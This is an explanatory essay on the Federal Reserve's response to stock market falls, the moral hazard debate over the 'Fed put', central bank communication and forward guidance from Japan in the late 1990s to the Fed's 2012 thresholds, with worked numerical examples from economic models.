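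The Fed was slower to help in 2018. Share prices began to slide in September, and Kevin Warsh, then out of office, co-wrote newspaper columns urging the Fed to treat the fall as a warning. The Fed still raised its rate in December and indicated that more increases would follow. By Christmas Eve the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost almost 20% from its September peak. The December rise was the last of that series (El Cronista, 2026). The Fed held its rate for the first half of 2019 and cut it in July, when inflation was close to the Fed's target.

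In March 2020 the pandemic closed much of the economy, and shares lost about a third of their value in five weeks. The Fed cut its rate by 1.5 points in two unscheduled steps and began buying bonds on a very large scale. It would surely have done most of this even if share prices had held up, because unemployment was about to soar. The other episodes are hard to interpret for the same reason, since bad news about the economy lowers share prices and also gives the Fed a reason to cut. A list of famous rescues is therefore poor evidence that the Fed reacts to the stock market itself.

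### How the Fed responds when shares fall

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen therefore studied every scheduled meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee, which meets eight times a year. For each interval between meetings, they calculated how much more shares returned than Treasury bills and compared this with later changes in the policy rate. They left out the day of each meeting, the day before it, and nearly all the days when the Fed changed its rate between meetings. The Fed's decisions may have moved share prices on those days, which would make cause and effect hard to separate.

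From 1994 to 2008, a 10% fall in share prices between Fed meetings predicted a policy rate 32 basis points lower at the next meeting and 127 basis points lower after a year. Rises in share prices mostly had no reliable relation to later policy. From late 1982 to 1993, there was no such pattern for falls, even though that period includes the 1987 crash. Greenspan's first rescue was therefore an exception at the time, and the regular response that investors later traced back to it began only in the mid-1990s.

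Most of the Fed's response to falling shares reflects the economic outlook. After 1994, when shares fell 10%, the Fed's staff on average cut the growth forecast they give the committee before each meeting by almost one percentage point over the next four quarters, and raised their unemployment forecast by about half a point. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen estimated a version of the Taylor rule that included share returns. If shares fell 10% before each of two successive meetings, the equation implied an interest rate cut of just over half a percentage point. When they added the staff's forecasts, the implied cut shrank by 69%, to about 0.17 points, which they could not distinguish statistically from zero.

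The Fed's staff don't seem to have overreacted to falling shares. After a 10% fall, they cut their growth forecasts by 0.96 points, professional forecasters outside the Fed cut theirs by 0.88, and actual growth turned out 0.97 points lower. Before 1994 the staff took little notice of share prices, though growth was about as closely related to them then. So the change in the mid-1990s looks more like the Fed learning to use a helpful signal than like a new wish to protect shareholders.

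The committee's discussions suggest why it watches shares. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen read the minutes of 184 meetings from 1994 to 2016 and classified 975 mentions of the stock market. When committee members discussed falling shares more often than usual, rate cuts tended to follow, but their remarks about rising shares had no such relation to policy. In about 38% of mentions, members treated the market as something that drives the economy, and in only 8% as a sign of where the economy was already heading. The most common explanation was that people spend less when their shares lose value. In 2007, American households owned $17.8 trillion of shares, so a 10% fall would have cost them $1.78 trillion. If they had cut their spending by 4 cents for each dollar lost, they would have spent $71 billion less, about half a percent of the economy's output.

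Committee members know that the public will read the minutes, so Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also studied transcripts, which the Fed releases after five years. In remarks by Greenspan and his successors Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, they again found the market described as a driver nearly three times as often as a predictor. They also found signs that members were reluctant to admit, even to each other, that share prices might affect policy directly.

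A harmless explanation for the asymmetry, from Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, is that inflation was low and steady in these years, so the Fed had little reason to raise rates when growth forecasts improved. Critics instead blame a deliberate doctrine. According to the Cato Institute's *Subprime Monetary Policy*, Greenspan argued in a December 2002 speech that central banks cannot detect asset bubbles and should not use monetary policy against them in any case. A central bank that follows this advice lets a boom continue and acts only after it collapses.

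### From a predictable rescue to excessive risk

In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen limited their verdict on overreaction to the Fed's response after a stock market fall. The Fed could respond sensibly to every fall and still encourage investors to take risks that make falls worse.

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and wants to survive the worst fall in share prices it thinks plausible. If that is 30%, it can borrow enough to hold about $33 million of shares. If it expects the Fed to step in and limit the fall to 20%, it can hold $50 million. If shares then fall 30%, it loses $15 million and cannot repay its lenders. The Fed put can cause harm in this way only if investors know about it and take more risk because of it, but they need not be right about how much protection they have. Miller, Weller and Zhang (2002), in *Moral Hazard and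 the US Stock Market*, argued that one-sided policy may have led investors to believe, mistakenly, that the Fed had insured them against large losses, so that they accepted an unusually small extra return for holding shares.

In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) showed how banks can make a rescue more likely by taking the same risk. In their model, banks invest in long-term projects, and in a crisis every project needs a second payment as large as the first or it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a crisis is one in four. Each dollar of a project produces 20 cents of early cash, and in a crisis lenders will advance 80 cents of the second payment. A careful bank with $10 million of its own keeps the early cash in reserve, so it can start $40 million of projects and finish them all even in a crisis. A bold bank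 with the same $10 million promises the early cash to short-term lenders, who lend it more in return, so it can start $50 million. Without a rescue, it loses every project in a crisis, so it finishes $37.5 million on average and would have done better to be careful.

Suppose that the central bank cuts interest rates far enough in a crisis for lenders to advance the whole second payment. The bold bank finishes all $50 million of its projects, and the careful bank has given up $10 million of projects for a reserve it did not need. Whether the central bank makes this cut depends on how many banks are bold. A rate cut affects the whole economy, so it also finances bad projects elsewhere and weakens the central bank's credibility. This harm is about the same whether one bank is in trouble or a hundred. The central bank won't accept it to rescue one bold bank, but if nearly all the banks are bold,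 refusing would mean losing most of the projects. Each bank therefore does best to be bold when the others are. The central bank would like to rule out a rescue in advance, but it is in the same position as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, which builds the levees once enough people have moved in.

Farhi and Tirole also found that banks in this position will try to get into trouble at the same time, because a bank that fails alone gets no help. Breaking up large banks would not solve the problem, because small banks that all make the same bet create the same pressure for a rescue. They recommended requiring banks to hold more liquid assets, or limiting their short-term debt. The run-up to the 2008 crisis partly fits this account. In January 2007, the investment vehicles that Citibank supported had short-term debt equal to 77% of the bank's equity, and the figure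 for the Dutch bank ABN Amro was 201%. But Farhi and Tirole note that banks also used these vehicles to get around capital rules, which would have been profitable even without the prospect of a rescue.

### Why refusing to respond can be worse

Bornstein and Lorenzoni argue in *Moral Hazard Misconceptions* (2017) that excessive borrowing can get worse if the Fed ignores falling shares. In their model, impatient investors borrow from savers to buy a risky asset. If its value falls, these investors cut their spending. Firms have set their prices in advance, so they respond by producing less and people lose work. Each borrower ignores how their own debt affects everyone else's income, so borrowers as a group take on too much.

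Bornstein and Lorenzoni compared a central bank that keeps its rate fixed after a shock with one that adjusts it. In their simplest case, investors borrow more when they expect the central bank to respond, as critics of the Fed put say, but they don't borrow too much, because the rate cut prevents the slump that would make the borrowing harmful. When the bank does not respond, investors borrow less, but still more than is good for the economy. In a numerical example, the best tax on borrowing was 5.2% with a fixed rate and 0.2% with a responsive one. Jeanne (2016), in *Bornstein and Lorenzoni's "Moral Hazard Misconceptions"*, compared the central bank's response to venture capital, which also shields entrepreneurs from losses and encourages them to take risks, but which nobody proposes to ban.

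This result can fail if the central bank cuts further than it needs to keep output steady because it also wants to help indebted investors. In some of their examples, a tax on borrowing then becomes useful again, and in others the best policy is a small subsidy. The two papers differ mainly on the purpose of the rate cut. In Farhi and Tirole's model, the economy would have enough spending without the cut, so pushing the rate below its normal level is wasteful. In Bornstein and Lorenzoni's, the waste comes from leaving the rate too high in a slump. Evidence that the Fed mostly followed growth forecasts from 1994 to 2008 fits the second model better.

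There is little direct evidence on whether the Fed put encouraged risk-taking. Investors knew about it, since the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* ran 222 articles on it up to 2018, with peaks in 2007 and 2018 when people wondered whether a new chairman would continue it. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen checked whether different groups borrowed more when options prices reflected less fear of large falls. They found this pattern among securities dealers before and during the financial crisis, but it disappeared in data that extended past the crisis. They found no such pattern among households, other businesses or the financial sector as a whole.

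Investors also seem to have underestimated the Fed. In *Stock Returns Over the FOMC Cycle*, Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen (2015) found that since 1994 investors had earned all of the extra return on shares in even-numbered weeks, counting from the Fed's last policy meeting. They linked this to news about policy. Shares rebounded in those weeks after bad falls, which suggests that the Fed was easing more than investors had expected. Investors cannot have taken extra risk because of help they did not expect, so the put probably caused less moral hazard than the size of the rate cuts alone would suggest.

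The concern rarely influenced the committee's votes. Of 2,102 votes between 1994 and 2018, 25 were dissents by members who thought easy policy was encouraging risk-taking in the markets.

### Whether investors still expect a rescue in 2026

Warsh, now chairman, has given investors reasons both to expect a rescue and to doubt one. In 2016 he complained that the Fed looked "asset price dependent", but in 2018 he urged it to heed falling share prices. Brune's *Warsh und der Fed-Put* (July 2026) called it an open question whether he would hold back if markets fell sharply. By December, The Business Times' *Time for Warsh to be himself* was urging him to begin withdrawing the implicit guarantee. But Darius Dale, founder of the research firm 42 Macro, said that the Fed put was "very much back" and that investors might be looking ahead to a rescue in 2027, according to Head Topics' *Fed Put Returns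 as Oil Above $100 Fuels Inflation Concerns* (2026).

Market prices are better evidence than either opinion. The S&P 500 fell 11.6% from its peak on 6 October 2026 before recovering part of the loss. Had the 1994 to 2008 pattern held, traders would have expected a rate cut soon afterwards, but futures prices implied that a rise in December was almost certain. Inflation had been above the Fed's target for more than five years, whereas in the earlier period it was low enough for the Fed to cut freely. Traders were evidently not counting on the Fed to reverse a fall of about 10%, though they may still have expected it to respond to a much larger one.

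## A central bank that reads the markets that read it

Until 1994 the Fed did not announce the interest rate it had chosen. According to Woodford's *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness* (2005), traders worked out the target from the bond trades the New York Fed made after each meeting. Many officials had believed that policy worked only if it took markets by surprise. A bank that says nothing can treat market prices as other people's opinions about the economy, but once it explains its plans, prices partly reflect what it has said, and it has trouble telling what it can still learn from them.

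The Fed issued its first statement on a rate decision on 4 February 1994, when it raised its rate for the first time in five years. Investors had not expected the rise, and the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 2.4% that day, according to Hürriyet Daily News. From 1999 the statements also indicated which way the rate was likely to move next, and in August 2003 the Fed began to signal its plans more openly. Investors sometimes misread the signals. In a conference discussion published by the Kansas City Fed (2005), one speaker recalled that markets had taken one signal to mean a half-point cut, but the Fed cut by a quarter point. He thought such misunderstandings were bound to happen during the move to more open signalling and were no reason to abandon it.

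In a 2002 speech that Faust and Leeper quote, Greenspan called openness an obligation of a central bank in a free and democratic society. Woodford argued for it on economic grounds. If people can tell what today's news implies for a bank's future decisions, long-term rates adjust as soon as the news arrives, and the bank can move its own rate by less. Woodford found that the signals the Fed had given since 2003 made its policy more predictable. He had made a stronger claim in 2001, when he told central bankers that successful policy was less about controlling overnight rates than about influencing expectations. Alan Blinder wrote in *Talking about Monetary Policy* that this overstated the case.

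### Forecasts that always equal the target

A central bank with an inflation target needs to know whether its present policy will meet that target. One proposal was for the bank to adjust its interest rate until private forecasts of inflation, or the forecasts implied by asset prices, equalled the target. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that this generally cannot work if people have rational expectations.

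A simplified version takes a few lines. Let *s* be the inflation rate that forecasters would expect if the bank left its policy alone, and *c* the amount by which they expect the bank to lower it. Their forecast is

*f* = *s* − *c*

The forecasters know *s*, but the bank does not and chooses *c* after reading *f*. If the bank always brought *f* to 2%, it would read 2% whatever *s* was and, having no other information, would choose the same *c* every time. But *f* would then rise and fall with *s*, so it could not always be 2%, and no fixed point exists.

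A less strict rule avoids the contradiction. Suppose the bank lowers inflation by nine times the gap between the forecast and the target, so that *c* = 9(*f* − 2). Then *f* − 2 = (*s* − 2)/10. If *s* is 7%, forecasters predict 2.5%, and the bank can still work out *s* from that small gap. But if a slip in compiling the forecasts makes the bank read 2.6%, it lowers inflation by 5.4 points instead of 4.5, and inflation comes out at 1.6%. An error of 0.1 points in the forecast causes an error of 0.9 points in inflation. Bernanke and Woodford found that rules close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that rules based on forecasts often allow several sets of self-fulfilling expectations. They concluded that private forecasts may help a bank, but that it needs its own model of the economy to set policy.

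The difficulty arises only if private forecasters know something that the bank does not. Orphanides and Williams found that under rational expectations, private forecasts only combine economic data that the bank already has. If people are still learning how the economy works, however, their forecasts contain useful information. The difficulty is therefore most likely to arise when the bank would gain most from using private forecasts.

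### Announcements that people trust too much

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that more precise public information can in principle do harm. It leaves each person better informed, and the harm comes from the way people use it. In their model, each person chooses an estimate of the state of the economy after hearing from a private source and a public announcement. People want to be right, but they also want to be close to everyone else's estimate, as a trader does who plans to sell a bond next week. Everybody has heard the announcement, so it is the better guide to what others think. If *r* is the weight that people put on matching others, they give the announcement a share of

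α/[α + (1 − *r*)β]

in their estimates. Here α is the precision of the announcement, meaning one divided by the variance of its errors, and β is the precision of private information. If the two are equally precise, people who cared only about the truth would give each a weight of one half. With *r* = 3/4, they give the announcement 80%, and its errors affect their decisions too much.

Morris and Shin also assumed that society gains nothing when people agree with one another, so that only accuracy counts. A slightly more precise announcement then does harm if

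α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

Take *r* = 3/4 and β = 1. With no announcement, the average squared error of people's estimates is 1. A very imprecise announcement, with α = 1/8, raises the error to 1.33. The error returns to 1 at α = 1/2 and falls to 0.68 at α = 1, when the announcement is as precise as private information.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that the right-hand side of the condition is never more than 1/8, so a more precise announcement can do harm only if the variance of its errors is over eight times that of the errors in an individual's own information. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any trader, and research had found the Fed's forecasts to be more accurate than private ones. Svensson concluded that the model actually favours openness.

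In their reply of the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but noted that a bank often has to decide whether to announce anything at all. An announcement then helps only if α/β is above 2*r* − 1, which is 0.9 when *r* is 0.95. They also considered a case in which a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold, so that everyone's private information contains the same error. Suppose the bank has one source that is free of this error and another that contains it. Its most accurate announcement would combine the two, but that would repeat part of what people already wrongly believe. In their example, people's average squared error is 0.39 if the bank combines the sources and 0.35 if it uses only the first.

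That example assumes that the shared error is twice as large in the bank's second source as in private information. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume the two are the same size, because the bank could average what people tell it. Under that assumption, the combined announcement lowers the squared error to 0.2. So whether openness helps in this version depends on whether conventional wisdom influences the bank more than the people it addresses, which is hard to measure.

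Svensson clearly has the stronger argument under Morris and Shin's original assumptions, but other assumptions shift the result in both directions. Christian Hellwig found that more public information improves welfare when firms have some power over their own prices, as they do in most models that central banks use. But James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the bank act on the economy as well as make announcements, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's conclusions. This makes sense, because a bank that can use its information to set its rate has less need for others to act on it.

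### Small steps that fool nobody

In Morris and Shin's model, traders give the bank's words too much weight. In *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (Stein and Sunderam, 2018), investors interpret the bank correctly, and the problem comes from the bank's attempts to soften their reaction. The model assumes that the Fed knows something about its long-run target for the policy rate that investors do not. Otherwise, bond prices would have no reason to move when the Fed announces a decision. The model also assumes that the Fed dislikes sharp changes in long-term rates, for example because they can damage heavily indebted financial firms.

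Suppose the Fed decides that its rate should eventually be 100 basis points higher. If it raises the rate by the full amount at once, long-term rates jump by about as much. It is tempted to raise the rate by less, so that investors think the change in its target is smaller. Let *k* be the fraction of the change that the Fed makes at once and *m* the fraction that investors think it makes. Investors divide the move they see by *m*, so they infer a change of *k*/*m* times the true size. The Fed chooses *k* to minimise

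(1 − *k*)² + *v*(*k*/*m*)²

The first term is the Fed's loss from missing its target, and *v* is the weight it gives to a calm bond market. The best choice is *k* = *m*²/(*m*² + *v*). If investors understand the Fed, *m* = *k* and the condition becomes *k*(1 − *k*) = *v*. With *v* = 0.16, the stable solution is *k* = 0.8. The Fed raises its rate by 80 basis points, investors divide by 0.8, and long-term rates rise by 100 points, as they would have if the Fed had moved the full 100. The Fed is now 20 points short of its target, and the bond market is no calmer.

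The Fed would do better if it made full moves and investors expected them, but it would not stick to this policy. If investors expected full moves, *m* would be 1 and the Fed would do best to move by only 86 points. This is the same problem that Kydland and Prescott described, although here the Fed does not want to create inflation. Stein and Sunderam suggest a remedy like Rogoff's, which is to appoint a central banker who cares less about the bond market than the public does.

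The Fed's small steps can make bond prices somewhat less volatile if its moves contain some noise, perhaps because it rounds them to quarter points. Investors then can't undo the smoothing exactly. In the examples with noise, appointing the right central banker reduces the Fed's total loss by 7% to 11% in the basic model, and by up to 63% when the adjustment takes three periods.

Investors' beliefs about the Fed can also be self-fulfilling. In one example, the Fed makes either 73% of a policy change at once or only 8%, depending on what investors expect. If they expect tiny steps, they read a great deal into each one, and the Fed becomes afraid to take a larger one. Something similar can happen with economic data. Suppose investors decide, for no good reason, that the Fed will act only if the monthly jobs report shows more than 200,000 new jobs, and the report shows 160,000. The Fed may consider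 the difference trivial, but acting would now surprise investors and upset the bond market, so it may wait, which seems to prove them right.

The record of the Fed's meetings supports the assumption about its motives. In March 1994, a few weeks after the first public statement, Greenspan told the committee that the rate would eventually have to reach 4% to 4.5%, but that a half-point move would create "far more instability than we realize". Mentions of financial markets in the transcripts roughly quadrupled between 1985 and 2011. The Fed also moves slowly. Economists estimate that its rate each quarter is about 85% of the previous quarter's rate plus 15% of the rate that economic conditions call for, so in a year it closes only about half of any gap between its rate and the one conditions call for.

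Simulations of the model reproduce the 85% figure but understate how long the Fed keeps moving in one direction. In actual data, the rate change in one quarter has a correlation of about 0.3 with the change two quarters earlier, while the highest value in the simulations was 0.12. Stein and Sunderam don't claim to explain all of the Fed's slowness, since a bank unsure how strongly the economy will respond also has reason to move in small steps. Caballero and Simsek (2022), in *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets*, offer another explanation, in which the Fed and investors disagree about future demand. The Fed partly accommodates the investors' view, and moves even more slowly because investors might misread the Fed's view.

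### Prices that repeat the bank's own view

In their 2006 reply to Svensson, Morris and colleagues warned that the better a bank becomes at shaping beliefs, the more it "will see merely its own reflection" in the market. Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, modeled this problem for forward guidance, a central bank's public statements about its future policy. In the model, the bank announces that it will set its rate partly by what the market implies, with weight λ, and partly by its own survey of the economy. Each trader has some private information and has heard a popular story about the economy. Traders profit mainly by guessing the bank's rate.

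If the bank uses the market, each trader has to guess what the other traders think, and the popular story is the best guide to that. Suppose private information is twice as precise as the story and traders care only about guessing the bank's rate. If the bank ignores the market, traders give their own information a weight of two thirds. If it sets λ to one half, the weight falls to one half. If it relied on the market entirely, the weight would be zero and prices would reflect only the popular story.

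A bank that can commit to a rule takes this into account and, in the example, chooses λ = 0.63. A bank that decides after traders have acted treats the information in prices as given and chooses 0.71. Since traders expect this, the bank ends up with worse information. In June 2026, Hürriyet Daily News reported that Kevin Warsh believed markets had become too dependent on the Fed's guidance, which is a related worry.

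Morris and Shin offer inflation swaps as a possible case. In these contracts, one side makes fixed payments and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be, so the fixed rate, or swap rate, measures expected inflation. Particularly after 2014, the swap rate began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields. If traders think a fall in the swap rate will lead the bank to ease policy, they buy bonds as soon as it falls, which lowers yields, and the two rates move together without any fresh news about inflation. But investors who liked the fixed payments could have produced the same pattern.

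Bond yields provide more systematic evidence. A promise to leave rates alone for a while should make yields react less to economic news. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Can more public information raise uncertainty*, tested this in seven countries, using periods up to 2016 when the policy rate was 1% or lower. Guidance that named a date more than a year and a half away removed almost all of the reaction. When the date was closer, yields reacted considerably more than they did without any guidance. They propose that weak guidance removes little uncertainty about rates but still leads traders to rely less on their own information. Traders then learn less from prices and respond more to public news. Ehrmann and colleagues built this model to fit a result they had already found, and only a few central banks had named such dates, so the explanation still needs an independent test.

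### Forecasts that people act on

A central bank's staff face the same circularity when they forecast inflation for the committee that sets the rate. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024) study a forecaster who wants only to be accurate and knows that a policymaker will act on the forecast, but doesn't know how strongly. The resulting forecast is biased towards the policymaker's target.

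Suppose the target is 2%, and the forecaster knows that inflation will be 6% if nobody acts. The policymaker is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to lower inflation by two points for each point the forecast is above the target. A forecast of 4% would be right on average, since inflation would be either 6% or 2%, and the average squared error would be 4. If the forecaster predicts 3.6%, inflation will be either 6% or 2.8%. The forecast is now below the average of 4.4%, but the average squared error is only 3.2. A higher forecast leads to a larger response when the policymaker does act, which spreads the possible outcomes further apart. The forecaster accepts some bias to reduce this spread. If the strength of the response were certain, the bias would disappear.

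The policymaker in this example takes the forecast at face value. The bias also appears when the policymaker knows how the forecaster makes the forecast. However, if the response is too uncertain, there is no stable relation between forecast and policy of the simple kind that Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu study. When such a policymaker makes the full correction on average, inflation is on target on average whatever the forecast was. An economist who compares past forecasts with actual inflation will then find no relation and may conclude that the forecasts were worthless, even though the policymaker used them well.

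The Fed's staff forecasts show a pattern of this kind. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and again at the end of that decade, a one-point higher forecast of inflation a year ahead went with actual inflation about one point higher. By the middle of the 2000s the relation had turned negative, and in the last years up to 2016 it was close to zero. The forecasts were also too high for some long periods and too low for others. Economists usually attribute such errors to forecasters who are irrational, or who fear mistakes in one direction more than the other. Feedback could produce the same errors without either cause. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu have not estimated how strong or how uncertain the committee's response was in each period, so they cannot yet show that it changed when their explanation requires.

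## Forecast or promise: forward guidance at zero interest rates, 1998 to 2012

Japan reached the zero lower bound about ten years before the United States. By 1998 its short-term interest rates had been under 1% for several years, its economy had stagnated since 1991, and the Bank of Japan maintained that it could do no more. A central bank normally lowers interest rates by buying short-term bonds with newly created money. When those bonds pay nothing, they are as good as cash to their owners, so buying them gives nobody a reason to spend more. The bank can then only buy long-term bonds or try to change what people expect it to do after the slump.

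### A promise to stay low for longer

The economist Paul Krugman began working on Japan to reassure himself that the Bank of Japan simply wasn't trying hard enough. His own model contradicted him, as he recalls in *It's Baaack, Twenty Years Later* (2018). The model, from Krugman (1998), in *It's Baaack*, has only two periods, now and later, and prices are fixed for now. In a simple case, output today is

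*y* = *y*\* × (*P*\*/*P*) / [*D*(1 + *i*)]

Here *y*\* is later output, *P* and *P*\* are the price levels now and later, *i* is the interest rate, and *D* is the weight people give to later spending compared with spending today. People spend more now if they expect to be richer later, if they expect prices to rise, or if saving pays little interest.

Suppose the economy can produce 100 today, people expect output of 95 later, perhaps because the workforce is shrinking, and *D* is 0.98. If people expect stable prices, a zero interest rate gives output today of 95/0.98, or about 97. Full employment would require an interest rate of about −3%, which the bank cannot set. But if people expect prices to be 3.2% higher later, output today reaches 100 with the interest rate still at zero.

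Printing money today does not produce that expectation by itself. If people think the bank will withdraw the money once the economy recovers, *P*\* stays where it was and output stays at 97, however much the bank prints. Krugman pointed out that the standard argument for why more money raises prices applies only when people expect the increase to last. The Bank of Japan greatly expanded the money supply in the 2000s and quickly reversed this when the economy seemed to be recovering, so people who had expected the expansion to be temporary were right.

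This is the reverse of the problem Kydland and Prescott described. In Krugman's model, the public is sure that the bank will keep inflation low as soon as it can, so the bank has to "credibly promise to be irresponsible". In Barro and Gordon's terms, the gain from surprise inflation, *b*, is small once the economy has recovered, so a bank that has promised extra inflation will no longer want to deliver it. A reputation like the one Volcker built makes this promise harder to believe.

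Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) restated the argument in terms of the interest rate. In their New Keynesian model, the best plan is to keep the rate at zero for some time after a bank that looked only at the outlook would start to raise it. People who expect this also expect a boom with somewhat higher inflation, so they spend more and cut prices less during the slump. The right date to raise the rate depends on how long the slump lasts and what else happens to the economy. The bank cannot name that date when the slump begins, so it has to promise a way of choosing it.

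One such promise is a target path for the price level. Suppose the path rises by 2% a year from 100, reaching 106 after three years, but a slump holds inflation to 1% and prices reach only 103. A bank that targets inflation ignores the shortfall and aims for 2% from then on, whereas a bank that targets the path has to make up the missing three points, for example with three years of 3% inflation. A worse slump therefore leads people to expect more inflation afterwards, without any new announcement. Eggertsson and Woodford found that a path for the price level, adjusted for the gap between output and capacity, came fairly close to the best possible commitment. In *Optimal monetary and fiscal policy in a liquidity trap* (2004), they concluded that a bank in this position can do much better by committing to take past shortfalls into account than by looking only ahead.

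### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

When the Fed's rate also reached zero, the Fed began to make statements about its future rate, and economists disagreed about whether these were promises of this kind. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, named the two possibilities. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the policy that will probably follow, without promising anything. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Only a central bank's reputation for honesty holds it to such a commitment.

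Suppose a central bank announces that its rate will stay at zero through year three. Before the announcement, people expected inflation of 1% in that year and output 1% below trend, for which the Taylor rule gives a rate of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 2, or 2%. If they take the announcement as a forecast, they conclude that the bank expects something worse, such as no inflation and output 2% below trend, for which the rule gives zero. Firms then expect fewer customers in year three and invest less today. If people take it as a promise, they still expect the recovery, along with a policy rate two points lower than the rule would give. Firms then expect more customers and invest more.

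The bond market reacts the same way in both cases. With a zero term premium and a policy rate of zero in the first two years, the three-year yield falls from about 0.67% to zero. A central bank therefore can't tell from a fall in yields after its announcement whether it has encouraged people or alarmed them.

### From "extended period" to calendar dates

In December 2008 the Fed's committee said it expected weak economic conditions to warrant exceptionally low rates "for some time". In March 2009 it changed this to "an extended period", which it kept until the summer of 2011. Both statements were worded as forecasts, with economic conditions as the reason for low rates, and forecasters seem to have read them that way. From 2009 to mid-2011, forecasters who lowered their predictions for interest rates tended to lower their predictions for inflation too, as they would if they took the statements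 as bad news about the economy.

On 9 August 2011 the committee replaced the phrase with a date, saying conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". It moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 in September 2012. Although a date looks more like a promise, the committee still wrote only that it "currently anticipates" these conditions. The economist Charles Calomiris, who commented on Campbell and colleagues' paper, objected that nobody could accuse the Fed of breaking its word if it changed its forecast and raised rates early. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, reported at the same conference that 98 of 100 market participants he had surveyed understood the latest statement as a forecast.

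Woodford, the other discussant, objected that Campbell and colleagues had treated "late 2014" as a possible example of the kind of commitment he and Eggertsson had recommended. He replied that they had never proposed a fixed date, and that an unconditional promise for almost three years would have been unwise. He also objected to giving a date as a forecast without explaining it. If people took a later date to mean a weaker economy, they would spend less, and the Fed would have done better to say nothing about future rates. He noted that the *New York Times* had reported the January announcement under the headline "Fed Signals That a Full Recovery Is Years Away".

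Others at the conference thought the statements had some force as promises. The economist Eric Swanson argued that the Fed would now find it harder to raise rates than if it had never given a date, and that this was enough for the mechanism Eggertsson and Woodford had described to work. Refet Gürkaynak gave the example of 2003, when the Fed, worried about deflation, said it would keep rates low for longer than markets expected. In his view, it then did so partly because it thought people had taken the statement as a commitment. Many people had since blamed those low rates for the housing bubble.

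### Agreement on the rate, disagreement on the reason

Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2018), in *Forward guidance and heterogeneous beliefs*, studied how individual forecasters reacted to the dates, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of a few dozen American forecasters that covers interest rates, inflation and consumption. Once the Fed gave dates, disagreement about short-term rates one and two years ahead fell to its lowest since the survey began asking about them in the early 1980s. Disagreement about inflation and consumption two years ahead did not fall to match, so it became unusually large given how closely forecasters agreed on interest rates.

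Andrade and colleagues called forecasters optimists if they revised both inflation and consumption growth by more than the average, and pessimists if they revised both by less. They also used forecasts made before the crisis to estimate the Taylor rule that forecasters had believed the Fed was following. They then calculated how much each forecaster would have changed the predicted interest rate if the Fed had kept to that rule. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, in two-year-ahead forecasts between the surveys before and after the August 2011 announcement.

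| Change in forecast | Optimists (19% of forecasters) | Pessimists (29%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| Inflation | +0.19 | −0.22 |
| Short-term interest rate | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Interest rate implied by the old rule | +0.35 | −0.37 |

The pessimists lowered their interest rate forecasts by almost exactly as much as the old rule required, given their gloomier view of the economy. The optimists expected a stronger economy but predicted a lower rate than the old rule would have given for it. By the autumn of 2012, after the third date, 36% of forecasters were optimists and 24% were pessimists.

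Some of this pattern follows from how Andrade and colleagues sorted the forecasters, since optimists raise their forecasts by definition. The surveys were also three months apart, so other news affected the answers. The change in how optimists linked inflation to interest rates is better evidence. The correlation between their revisions to the two forecasts was 0.41 before August 2011 and −0.26 afterwards, although the second figure is imprecise because there were so few forecasters. Among pessimists, the correlation stayed positive.

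The optimists could have made their forecasts without believing in a binding promise, and few of Meyer's respondents believed in one. Meyer himself thought the Fed had changed its reaction function to give more weight to unemployment. A forecaster who agreed with him would also have predicted better growth and lower rates than the old rule implied. The survey therefore shows that some forecasters expected easier policy than before, but not whether they thought the Fed had bound itself or had changed its priorities.

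Andrade and colleagues then built a New Keynesian model with both kinds of reader. Suppose the bank knows that the slump will last eight quarters and announces zero rates for twelve. People who trust the bank to keep a promise expect eight quarters of slump followed by four of extra stimulus, and spend more. People who don't trust it expect twelve quarters of slump, and spend less. The rate is zero throughout the slump in both cases, so nothing the bank does before the eighth quarter can show the second group that they are wrong. In the models of Backus, Driffill and Barro, by contrast, every period of low inflation gave people some evidence about the bank.

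If only a few people doubt a central bank's promise to keep rates low, the bank may do best to extend the promise so that everyone else spends enough to make up for them. If many people doubt it, each additional quarter of promised low rates makes them more pessimistic and does more harm than good. Even a bank that could keep its promise may then prefer to give only a forecast. Earlier research had concluded that a bank with imperfect credibility could always compensate by promising a longer period of low rates.

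### Thresholds for unemployment and inflation

In December 2012 the Fed replaced the dates with thresholds. It said it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained steady. Charles Evans, the president of the Chicago Fed and one of Campbell's co-authors, had proposed thresholds of 7% for unemployment and 3% for inflation. People can check a threshold against published figures. Calomiris, who opposed further easing, accepted that Evans's version would be a real commitment, because the Fed would lose its reputation if it broke its word.

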